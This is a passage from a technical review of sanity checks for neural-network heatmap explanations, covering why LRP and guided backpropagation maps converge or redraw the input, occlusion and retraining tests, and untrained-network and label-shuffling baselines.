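| PatternAttribution | Converged more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided backpropagation | Converged |
| LRP-0 | Did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Did not converge |

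Sixt and colleagues report that the converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. That figure alone is not conclusive, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14 per cent of that length. On the six-layer network, however, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999, which corresponds to a difference of less than 0.15 per cent. Class information can evidently disappear from z+ maps even in a shallow network.

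LRP-0 avoids the problem because its matrices contain negative entries, and on ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient-times-input. DeepLIFT also avoids it. Although DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, negative weights move relevance from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

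The evidence for PatternAttribution is weaker. This method estimates which part of each unit's input carries signal and multiplies the weights by that estimate. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it converges, and their explanation relies on measurements from a single set of estimated patterns.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, so its backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices and the theorem doesn't apply. Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed it separately in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations* (2018). Sixt and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the method tends to reconstruct the input instead of explaining the network's decision.

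A network with one wide hidden layer illustrates how this can happen. Let unit $i$ have random input weights $w_i$ and output weight $v_i$. The guided-backpropagation map is

$$\sum_i \mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x>0]\;\max(v_i,0)\;w_i$$

A random weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, but the condition $w_i\cdot x>0$ keeps only those within 90° of the image $x$. When we add these up with positive coefficients, their components along $x$ accumulate and their other components mostly cancel. With enough units, the sum is nearly proportional to $x$. Choosing another class changes the coefficients but produces almost the same picture.

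The plain gradient has $v_i$ where this formula has $\max(v_i,0)$. If the output weights are random, about half of them are negative, so the components along $x$ cancel as well and the image does not appear.

The recovery is only partial because a real layer has a limited number of filters. Small filters make it more complete, since a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights whose random components need to cancel. Trained filters aren't random, so the calculation explains why the method tends to redraw its input but can't predict exactly what a map from a trained network will look like.

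### What the proposed repairs fix

Composite rules are the most common fix. They use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that this prevented convergence in the fully connected layers and that randomising the weights changed the maps. But convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers, where the alpha-beta rule applied. The upper layers could make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but not pick out different details inside them.

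The composite helped less with ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, so a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to connect every position with almost every other. As a result, the maps still converged across the whole image.

Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, computes one z+ map for the chosen class and one for all other classes together. It divides each map by its sum, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive part. The subtraction removes the pattern that the maps share, so the remainder depends on the class. But if the matrix product is almost rank one, the remainder is tiny. In the ten-layer example, it would be at most about two millionths of the total relevance. Display software would stretch this remainder to the full range of colours. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive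 LRP does not remove the underlying convergence.

Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced competition at the last layer with contrastive excitation backpropagation. Hidden units receive positive relevance if they support the class and negative relevance if they oppose it, with each group's total scaled to magnitude 1. The z+ rule then carries both kinds of relevance down to the input. In the small network with output weights −1 and 2, the hidden units receive −1 and 1, and the map is $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.

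This map is much further from the original z+ map than $(3.3,1.7)$ was, so the repair makes the result more sensitive to the output weights. But the map shows $x_1$ as evidence against the class, although setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit from 5 to 2. The score is negative because the rule weights the two hidden units equally, even though their contributions are −1 and 6. The negative entries also enter only at the last layer, and Sixt and colleagues point out that with more fully connected layers below it, the maps would become insensitive to the class again.

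A user can also give negative contributions more weight by raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. Large enough values stop the rule from converging, but Sixt and colleagues found that the maps became rather noisy. None of these changes produces a clean map that also responds fully to the upper layers.

### Splitting the network in two

Instead of changing the relevance rule, Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as a difference $f=g-h$, where $g$ and $h$ have no negative weights. Each activation $a$ becomes a pair with $a=a^+-a^-$, and each negative weight becomes a positive one that carries values to the opposite member of the next layer's pair. The identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)=\max(p,q)-q$ writes each ReLU output as a difference of the same kind, so the network's output doesn't change.

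Their attribution method, SplitLRP, starts from the value of $g$ and applies LRP with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to the split network. For the small network, $g=7$ and $h=2$, and the SplitLRP map is $(6,1)$. Starting from $h$ instead gives $(0,2)$. Subtracting the second map from the first gives $(6,-1)$, which is the gradient-times-input map. SplitLRP shows no evidence against the class because it starts only from $g$.

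After the output weights change, the SplitLRP map is $(4,3)$, and its cosine similarity with the original map is 0.89. SplitLRP responds more than the z+ rule in this example because a negative output weight sends relevance along a different route instead of blocking it. But if the activations are non-negative, every matrix in SplitLRP's backward pass is also non-negative, so we should expect it to converge in a deep network for the same reason as z+.

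The published results are compatible with this but don't test it directly. On VGG-16, Zimmermann and Loho computed the SplitLRP map at a late convolutional layer, and its brightest pixel fell on the object in 87 per cent of images, compared with 68 and 61 per cent for two versions of LRP with the gamma rule. On ResNet-18 they traced the relevance back to the first convolutional layer, and SplitLRP achieved only 59 per cent, compared with 85 for the gamma rule. More matrices in the product could explain the drop, but the networks also differ in other ways. The random-logit test would show whether they do, and it takes little computation.

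### Do bounded scores explain the insensitivity?

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give a different explanation of LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. They presented the work at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. Like Sixt and colleagues, they write LRP as a product of matrices, but they ask how large the scores can become. For the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1+\beta$ and a starting relevance of 1, the scores of a network with $n$ layers lie in a range no wider than

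$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}\quad\text{for }\beta>0,\qquad 1\quad\text{for }\beta=0$$

Neither bound contains the weights. The corresponding bound for the gradient is the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, so it can become very large. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan argue that this difference explains why randomising the upper layers affects LRP so little.

Bounded scores can't fully explain why a map keeps its pattern. A rule could assign all the relevance to one pixel and use the weights to decide which. Its scores would always lie between 0 and 1, but the map could change completely when the weights did. Testers also normalise maps before comparing them, which removes differences in size. For $\beta=1$ in a network with 16 layers, the bound is about 3.2 billion, which hardly restricts the scores. Convergence to rank one is the better explanation because it concerns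 the direction of the map.

Much of LRP's apparent stability in the paper's experiments is also a matter of scale. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan averaged maps over several noisy copies of an image, repeated this with new copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. For ResNet-50 with 25 copies, the median distance for the squared gradient was 447 times that for the z+ rule. After they scaled the averages to equal length, the ratio fell to 2.2. The z+ maps were still steadier, perhaps partly because the rule produces nearly the same pattern for any signal from the upper layers.

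### The case from occlusion

Binder and colleagues defended LRP and guided backpropagation with a variant of remove-and-classify. They made a blurred copy of each photograph and divided the original into patches 8 or 15 pixels wide. They took the 30 patches with the highest average attribution, replaced them one after another with the matching blurred patches, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. Thirty of the larger patches cover at most about 13 per cent of the area of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

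The test used the same three networks and 1,000 photographs as Binder and colleagues' randomisation experiments. Their defence relies on the lead over the gradient-based methods found in this test.

They also question the purpose of randomising a network. A partly random network is implausible given its training data, and they see no connection between its heatmaps and any practical use of a well-trained model. Occlusion at least tests the model that people will use. This is a reasonable objection to the randomised-weights test. It doesn't apply to the random-logit test, which leaves the trained network and the photograph unchanged, and the z+ rule fails that test too.

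One LRP variant in these experiments helps show where LRP differs from the gradient methods. It chooses $\beta$ separately for each unit, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance matches the ratio in the unit's inputs. If the positive contributions add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$, then $\beta=N/(P-N)$, and the alpha-beta rule reduces to LRP-0 when there are no biases. But Binder and colleagues cap $\beta$ at 3. The variant therefore differs from gradient-times-input only in units where $P$ exceeds $N$ by less than a third. In these units the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which makes the maps noisy.

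### What blurring can miss

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altered photographs are somewhat implausible and that different ways of altering them give different results. They chose blurring because it keeps a patch's colours and so produces less obvious outliers than random pixels.

Blurring also barely alters a patch that is already smooth. Only blurring patches with edges or texture can lower the probability much, so the test favours maps that follow edges, as guided-backpropagation maps do. An edge detector might do well too, so including one in the comparison would show how much of the advantage comes from the network and how much from the photograph.

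Zimmermann and Loho, whose results partly support Binder and colleagues, used a different kind of occlusion. They replaced individual pixels with the image's mean colour, 112 at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The table gives the area under the curve of the fall in the class's logit as they replaced the first 20 per cent of pixels, so higher values mean a faster fall. Where they reported a method at two layers, the table gives the value for the layer nearer the input.

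| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2.302 | 1.757 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 1.918 | 1.737 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.851 | 1.226 |
| Random scores | 1.585 | 1.067 |
| SplitLRP | 1.473 | 0.697 |
| Occlusion | 1.217 | 1.030 |

Guided backpropagation and LRP with the gamma rule again beat integrated gradients. The comparison on VGG-16 somewhat favored these two methods, because Zimmermann and Loho used 50 validation images to choose layers for them. They describe SplitLRP as competitive on faithfulness, but it did worse than random scores on both networks.

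The last row casts doubt on the test itself. Occlusion directly measures how much the output falls when part of the image is covered, yet it also did worse than random scores. Random scores spread the replaced pixels over the whole photograph and damage its texture everywhere, whereas a map made of compact patches leaves most of the image intact. The test's results therefore probably depend on how finely scattered a map is, as well as on whether it highlights the right pixels.

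### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2018) designed a variant called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with implausible images. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset's images, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because this network has seen such images during training, a drop in accuracy can't be due to their strangeness. ROAR requires a complete training run for every method and every proportion of removed pixels.

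Guided backpropagation loses its advantage under ROAR. Sixt and colleagues report that it did as badly as integrated gradients, and that both did worse than a random baseline. Only one of the two methods converges, so ROAR can't be used to distinguish methods that converge from those that don't.

ROAR also changes what the experiment measures, from which pixels the original network used to whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to learn the task. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives all the credit to that feature. After ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second feature and is just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test.

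### Can both findings hold?

A map can do well on an occlusion test even if it doesn't depend on the class being explained. Most ImageNet photographs are labelled with a single object, and that object usually activates the network's features more strongly than the background does. A method that highlights strongly activated regions will therefore highlight the object, and blurring those regions will lower the probability of the object's class. The method would produce the same map for any other class, but an occlusion test that uses only maps for the predicted class can't show this.

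Sixt and colleagues give the same reason why the problem went unnoticed for so long. They add that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as using LRP on brain scans to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features may be enough and the images contain little conflicting evidence. It matters much more when a user wants to know why a network chose one breed of dog over another.

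There may also be a trade-off between the two properties. The conference supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that occlusion results got worse when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. High $\beta$ and low $\gamma$ preserve negative contributions and so work against convergence. For one transformer, the supplement presents $\gamma=10$ as too low and $\gamma=1000$ as appropriate. At $\gamma=1000$, a positive weight counts about a thousand times as much as a negative weight of the same size, which is almost the z+ rule. A user who tunes LRP for the best occlusion score may therefore choose a setting that cannot distinguish between classes.

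An occlusion test is fairer on photographs that contain two objects the network knows, such as a cat and a dog. The experimenter blurs the patches that the "cat" map ranks highest and records both logits, then does the same with the "dog" map. If the maps are specific to their classes, blurring the patches from each map should lower that class's logit more than the other class's. If the z+ maps for the two classes are almost the same, the two logits would fall in nearly the same proportion whichever map is used, even if z+ did very well on photographs of a single animal.

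## What heatmaps of untrained networks look like, and why

An untrained network's heatmap often shows a recognisable object, because randomising the weights changes neither the input image nor the architecture. A heatmap can therefore look similar before and after randomisation even when the relevance rule isn't the cause. The image and architecture may also explain part of what a trained network's heatmap looks like.

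### Multiplying by the image

On a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, because each pixel's score is its random weight. Adebayo and colleagues point out that gradient-times-input and integrated gradients give a noisy copy of the image. A viewer can recognise a bird from the original image in that copy even though the model is untrained.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" isolated this effect without a network. The experiment multiplied a fixed image $x$ elementwise by two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, which stood in for gradients, and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when many of its pixels were zero.

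A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is non-zero and these pixels are all equally bright. Both absolute maps then have zeros in the same places, and the order of the other pixels is random. If tied pixels get their average rank, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

$$\rho=\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

For a handwritten digit on a black background, $p$ is roughly 0.2, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.98. With half the pixels non-zero, $\rho$ is 0.86, and with no zeros it is 0. The signed correlation averages zero for any $p$, provided the entries of the random vectors are as likely to be negative as positive.

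Pixels of varying brightness have a similar effect even if none is exactly zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the correlation between the logarithms of the two absolute maps is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

For normally distributed $u$, the second variance is about 1.23. The correlation is then 0.45 if the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only 0.03 if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. How much of the image shows in the heatmap therefore depends on how the experimenter scaled the pixel values. Programs for ImageNet classifiers usually subtract the dataset's average colour first, so pixels near that average get low scores and unusually dark or bright ones stand out.

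A tester can repeat the experiment on any set of images in a few seconds. The result shows how similar two gradient-times-input maps would be if their gradients had nothing in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, and the result looked strikingly like the saliency maps. They took this as a sign that the methods mostly use the edges of an image. However, they compared the images only by eye, and some of the methods also multiply by the photograph, which accounts for part of the likeness in those cases.

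### Edges from one random filter

The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the image, yet its map can still show edges. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network, which slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij}),\qquad z_{ij}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

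Away from the border, each pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to nine of the $z$ values. It enters $z_{i+k,\,j+l}$ with weight $w_{kl}$, and a change in it reaches the output only if the ReLU at that position is active. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The image affects a pixel's gradient only by determining which of the nine surrounding units are active. In an evenly lit area, these units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units may switch, which changes the gradient there.

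A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the filter weights be $w_{-1}=-2$, $w_0=2$ and $w_1=1$, and let the brightness along the row jump from 1 to 3:

$$x=(\dots,1,1,1,3,3,3,\dots)$$

The unit at the last dark pixel receives $-2\times3+2\times1+1\times1=-3$ and switches off, while all the others stay on. The gradient for the six pixels shown is $(1,0,-1,3,1,1)$. It is 1 in both flat areas and differs only at the three pixels around the jump.

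If the brightness falls from 3 to 1 instead, every unit stays on and the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the edge doesn't appear on the map. A rise from 1 to 1.4 doesn't appear either, because it is too small to switch a unit off. One random filter therefore marks only edges with a suitable direction and contrast. A layer with many filters would mark more edges.

Adebayo and colleagues obtained edge-like maps from this network with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The gradient and guided backpropagation must give the same map here because no negative signal reaches a ReLU. We therefore can't use this network to explain why the two methods differ in deep random networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutions.

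### Untrained networks that find objects

Deep untrained networks can also reveal roughly where an object is. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, examined the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 with Kaiming initialisation. This layer has 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. They summed the channels at each position, treated positions with above-average totals as the object, and used those positions to predict a box. A prediction counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered together.

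The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Class activation mapping (CAM) weights each channel by its connection to the chosen class and then adds the channels up. The figures for untrained networks are averages over three random initialisations.

| Source of the box | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed channels, trained ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
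| Summed channels, untrained ResNet-50 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| CAM, trained ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| CAM, untrained ResNet-50 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| Summed activations, trained ViT-Base | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Summed activations, untrained ViT-Base | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |

A box around the whole image does well on ImageNet because many photographs contain one large object. The trained ResNet-50 improves on this baseline by 13.1 points and the untrained one by 9.4, so the untrained network achieves about 70 per cent of the trained network's improvement. On CUB-200 the share is nearly 90 per cent. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a fixed box in the middle of the image would have been a stricter control.

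CAM loses the ability to indicate the object because random class weights are positive for some channels and negative for others, so the object's outline largely cancels when the channels are combined. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM uses the same weights apart from a constant factor, which helps explain why its maps change so much under randomisation, even though the channels they combine would still indicate the object.

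Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in smooth regions as a network gets deeper. Their experiments support this only in part. Accuracy on ImageNet was 48.2 per cent with ResNet-50, 41.3 with only its first stage, and 50.0 with a deeper version. Replacing ReLU with arctan lowered accuracy to 36.6 per cent, below the whole-image box, but the sigmoid still reached 45.5, and softplus, which never outputs exactly zero, reached 51.0. Evidently units don't have to switch off completely, and it may be enough for an activation function to shrink negative values and let positive ones grow without limit.

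*When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020), a study of object recognition, cites Saxe and colleagues (2011) for another reason random weights can be useful. Some combinations of convolution and pooling respond to particular spatial frequencies and tolerate shifts in the image without any training. Adebayo and colleagues cite another example, in which a randomly initialised network fitted to a single damaged picture could remove noise and fill in missing parts.

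The effect varies between architectures. On ImageNet, an untrained VGG-16 scored 40.8 per cent, barely better than the whole-image box. An untrained AlexNet, which is older and shallower, scored 34.6. An untrained Inception v3, the network used in the best-known 2018 experiments, scored 52.2, slightly more than the trained ResNet-50. A heatmap that falls on the object is therefore weak evidence of learning, particularly in the deeper networks. Studies that score heatmaps by how well they locate objects should report the untrained network's score next to the trained one's.

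### When only the upper layers are random

Partway through a downward cascade, the network has the form $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a faithful map should keep some of its structure at this stage.

If the lower layers $\phi$ don't respond to a pixel, the output $g(\phi(x))$ can't depend on it, whatever the weights of the upper layers $g$. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after $g$ is randomised. To illustrate this, Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps with a composite of rules. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomisation, while grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed faint. A map that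 explained only the total activation at layer 12 had much the same structure.

The argument is exact for pixels that $\phi$ ignores completely. It doesn't determine the order of the remaining pixels, which could change entirely. The illustration also relies on the gamma rule, with $\gamma$ decreasing from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. This rule favours positive contributions, so some of the persistence could come from the same kind of convergence that occurs with the z+ rule.

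**Skip connections.** The skip connections of a residual network such as ResNet-34 add the signal from before each block of layers to the block's output, so part of the signal stays the same if the experimenter randomises one layer inside the block. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above the block as linear and split the output into two parts:

$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the randomised weights, so only $A$ changes. If the attribution method is linear, meaning that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, the map of $B$ also stays the same.

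The sizes of the two parts then determine how much change to expect. Suppose the map of $B$ is twice as large as that of $A$, measured by the square root of the sum of squared scores, and the map of $A$ is uncorrelated with everything else before and after randomisation. The cosine similarity between the complete maps before and after is then $4/(4+1)=0.8$, and a lower value would count against the method. When Binder and colleagues randomised a convolution in the last block of ResNet-34, relevance through the skip connection hardly changed. Relevance through the randomised path changed a great deal but was too small to alter the overall map much.

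This reasoning applies to single-layer randomisation but not to a downward cascade, which randomises the output layer first. Once that layer is random, the new logit no longer contains a fixed part of the old one.

**Strong activations.** Random weights can change the sign and size of every contribution, but a large activation will still usually contribute more than a small one. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for one unit. Let the unit receive $n_L$ strong and $n_S$ weak activations, all non-negative, with each strong one at least $K$ times as large as each weak one. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong activations' total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak ones' total equals or exceeds it is at most

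$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}$$

This is the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution, because each total is normally distributed with mean zero and the ratio of two such independent totals is Cauchy.

With 10 strong activations, 90 weak ones and $K=10$, $\gamma$ is 3 and the probability is at most 0.093. If the strong activations are only three times as large as the weak ones, the limit rises to 0.25. An absolute map would also show the weak group as stronger when its total is large and negative, which doubles both limits.

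A heatmap's brightness depends on the score per pixel, so the average contribution is a better guide than the total. For averages, $\gamma$ becomes $\sqrt{n_L/n_S}$, or one third in this example. With $K=10$, the probability falls to about 0.011, or 0.021 if either sign counts. Binder and colleagues also applied the limit for totals to activations from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over 1,000 photographs, and found rather low probabilities.

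The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues extend it to whole heatmaps only by argument and example. The mechanism is still familiar, since multiplying strong activations by random weights preserves their pattern just as multiplying an image by a random vector preserves its outline.

### How much a faithful map should change

How much a faithful map should change depends on what remains of the trained network. If randomising a single layer of a residual network leaves the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, a similar map is correct.

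Once the output layer is random, a map's signs should carry no information about the original class. For the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the signed correlation with the original map is guaranteed to average zero at this step, so an average near zero is not evidence in the method's favour. Most initialisations are symmetric around zero, so any set of output weights is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs exactly reverses the map, and the two correlations with the original cancel.

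Absolute maps may legitimately stay similar at this stage, and Binder and colleagues warn that the test is most misleading when it uses absolute scores. They propose measuring change only on features the intact layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these corrections are hard to define in general and may have to be designed separately for each architecture.

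A simpler check uses a map of the total activation at the last intact layer, which Binder and colleagues computed for VGG-16. The tester can calculate the partial rank correlation between the original and randomised heatmaps, controlling for their resemblance to this activation map. If little correlation remains, the lower layers are enough to explain why the two heatmaps look similar.

When every layer is random, these allowances no longer apply, and the heatmap should resemble the original heatmap only as much as the image and architecture make unavoidable.

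### Using an untrained network as a baseline

The untrained-network baseline is the heatmap the same method produces for the same architecture with freshly initialised weights. As in the randomised-weights test, only the weights should change, and the tester needs several seeds. Cao and Wu found little variation between initialisations, but their scores are averages over whole datasets, and the map of a single photograph can vary much more.

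The maps should appear side by side under the same colour rule, for example the photograph, the trained network's map and three untrained ones. A useful test is whether a colleague can pick out the trained network's map without labels. If the colleague can't reliably do this across many photographs, readers won't be able to tell from the map what the network learned either.

An edge detector is a good second control because it shows how much of the resemblance comes from edges alone. Its output has no negative values, so it is best compared with maps of absolute attribution values. Suppose the trained map has a rank correlation of 0.60 with the untrained map and 0.58 with the edge picture. Edges could then account for most of what the two networks' maps share. If the correlation with the edge picture were only 0.10, the architecture would be adding something else, such as a broad bright region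 around the object. Cao and Wu's results suggest this can happen. EdgeBox, a program that proposes object boxes from edges, scored 31.8 per cent on ImageNet and 32.7 on CUB-200, well below the untrained ResNet-50 on both.

Subtracting the untrained map from the trained one does not, in general, isolate what the network learned, because the result depends on the random draw. For the small two-input network from earlier sections, the trained gradient-times-input map was $(6,-1)$, and one fully random draw gave $(1,-0.25)$. Subtracting gives $(5,-0.75)$. But the same draw with the signs of its output weights reversed is just as likely. Its map is $(-1,0.25)$, and subtracting that gives $(7,-1.25)$. Averaging over many draws doesn't help, because the average signed map approaches zero, so subtracting it barely changes the trained map.

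Absolute maps don't cancel in this way, but subtracting the untrained map from the trained one can remove credit that a feature deserves. Suppose the trained map gives a bird's beak 0.9 and the sky 0.3, while the untrained map gives them 0.8 and 0.1. Subtraction leaves the beak with 0.1 and the sky with 0.2. The beak loses most of its score because its strong edges also score highly in the untrained map, even if the trained network relies on it heavily.

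For linear methods such as gradient-times-input, subtracting one network's map from another's gives exactly the map of the difference between their logits. This would be useful if the untrained network were a component of the trained one, as $B$ was in the case of skip connections. But a freshly initialised network is a separate function, and the difference depends on an arbitrary seed.

### Trained from scratch or pretrained

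A comparison from May 2026 raises the related question of whether heatmaps depend more on a network's weights when the network has had more training. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared two versions of ResNet-50. They trained one from scratch on about 5,000 training photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. The other was pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs before they fine-tuned it on the pet dataset. Both networks were trained, so neither serves as an untrained baseline.

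For the randomisation test, Cedro and Chlebus reinitialised ten randomly chosen layers and measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. They used 32 test images for each of three seeds. They also measured how well the maps located the animals, using a localisation score. If the animal covers $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the $n$ pixels with the highest attribution that lie on it. The animals cover 29.7 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.30.

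GradientSHAP, one of the five methods, averages gradients over noisy inputs and several reference inputs, then multiplies by the difference between input and reference. Feature permutation swaps patches between images and records the effect on the network's output.

| Method | Change, from scratch | Change, pretrained | Localisation, from scratch | Localisation, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
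| Gradient | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.331 | 0.367 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.713 | 0.994 | 0.339 | 0.358 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.801 | 0.996 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.458 |
| Feature permutation | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.328 | 0.372 |

Every method's maps changed more on the pretrained network. For integrated gradients, the remaining correlation fell from 0.287 to 0.006, but the localisation score rose by only about 0.02. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes heatmaps depend more on learned weights but does not consistently improve localisation.

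Noise could explain part of the first result, because noisy maps score well on this kind of test, and the gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP maps all look noisy in the example from the pretrained network. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, but their change also rose from 0.593 to 0.904, so the Grad-CAM result is better evidence of a real difference.

The evidence on localisation is less negative than the overall count suggests. Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 tests of pretraining across three datasets, two network families, five methods and two localisation measures. Pretrained networks did better in 15, networks trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference. But half the tests used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, which failed to converge on two of the three datasets. In the 30 ResNet-50 tests, the pretrained network did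 better in eight and the network trained from scratch did better in three, with one tie.

The features of the network trained from scratch may have stayed closer to random ones, so that replacing ten layers changed less. Cedro and Chlebus didn't include an untrained ResNet-50, which could have tested this. If this explanation is right, maps from the network trained from scratch should resemble untrained maps more than the pretrained network's maps do. Reinitialising ten layers may also have disrupted one network's output more than the other's, which correlating the logits would show.

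## Retraining on changed labels and on tasks with a known answer

A heatmap can depend on a network's weights without depending on what the network learned about its classes, because it may reflect only the general-purpose filters that any training produces. Replacing the weights with random values can't reveal this, since it removes those filters along with everything else the network learned.

A second trained network is therefore often a better comparison than an untrained one. If it has the same architecture but learned a different task from similar images, its weights have a similar scale and its early filters are probably similar too. A difference between the maps is more likely to come from the task. But two networks that learn the same task from different random initial weights also give somewhat different maps, so the tester should measure that difference first and then check whether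 changing the task produces a larger one.

The choice of score matters here as well. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed maps of 190 Fashion-MNIST pictures for two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify clothing and the other to classify MNIST digits. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of about zero. For guided backpropagation, the figures were 0.81 and 0.51. The rank correlations seem to be for signed maps, since gradient-times-input also scored about zero, and the black backgrounds would have given its absolute maps a much higher correlation. For two variants of SmoothGrad that never give negative scores, the correlation was 0.37, so the two networks' maps were probably more similar in which pixels they highlighted than in the signs of the scores.

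### Shuffling the labels

The label-randomisation test compares the maps of a network trained on true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The experimenter should give both networks the same test images and compute the maps for the same class number.

The second network must train long enough to memorise its labels, so Adebayo and colleagues set a threshold of 95 per cent training accuracy. If training stopped at 20 per cent, the network's weights might still be close to their random starting values, and the comparison would be little more than another randomised-weights test. If accuracy on new images is clearly above chance (about 10 per cent for ten classes), something went wrong with the shuffle.

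In the 2018 experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training on random labels substantially changed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps and made the Grad-CAM maps more disconnected. Guided-backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit stayed easy to recognise. This was most noticeable on MNIST, where the background is black, but also occurred on Fashion-MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

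A low signed correlation in this test is weak evidence that an attribution method is good. With two equally common classes, any shuffled labelling is as likely as its opposite. Training on the opposite labelling gives, on average, the same networks with their two outputs swapped, which flips the sign of the map for the difference between the two logits. For gradient-times-input, the signed correlation with the original map therefore averages zero over many shuffles, regardless of the method's quality.

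High similarity between absolute maps is also hard to interpret, because a network that has memorised random labels has still learned to tell the training images apart. MNIST images differ in their strokes, while their corners are almost always black, so a correct map of this network would also fall on the digit. The network has probably learned filters for edges and curves too, which help to distinguish images under any labelling, but it can't have learned which strokes make a zero. If a user only wants to know which region the network responds to, the two maps may be similar and both correct, but a user who wants to know why the original network chose zero and not eight needs a map that changes in this test.

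### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld raise a similar objection to the randomised-weights test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The two maps then look alike because of the task, even if the method depends on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same thing happens there.

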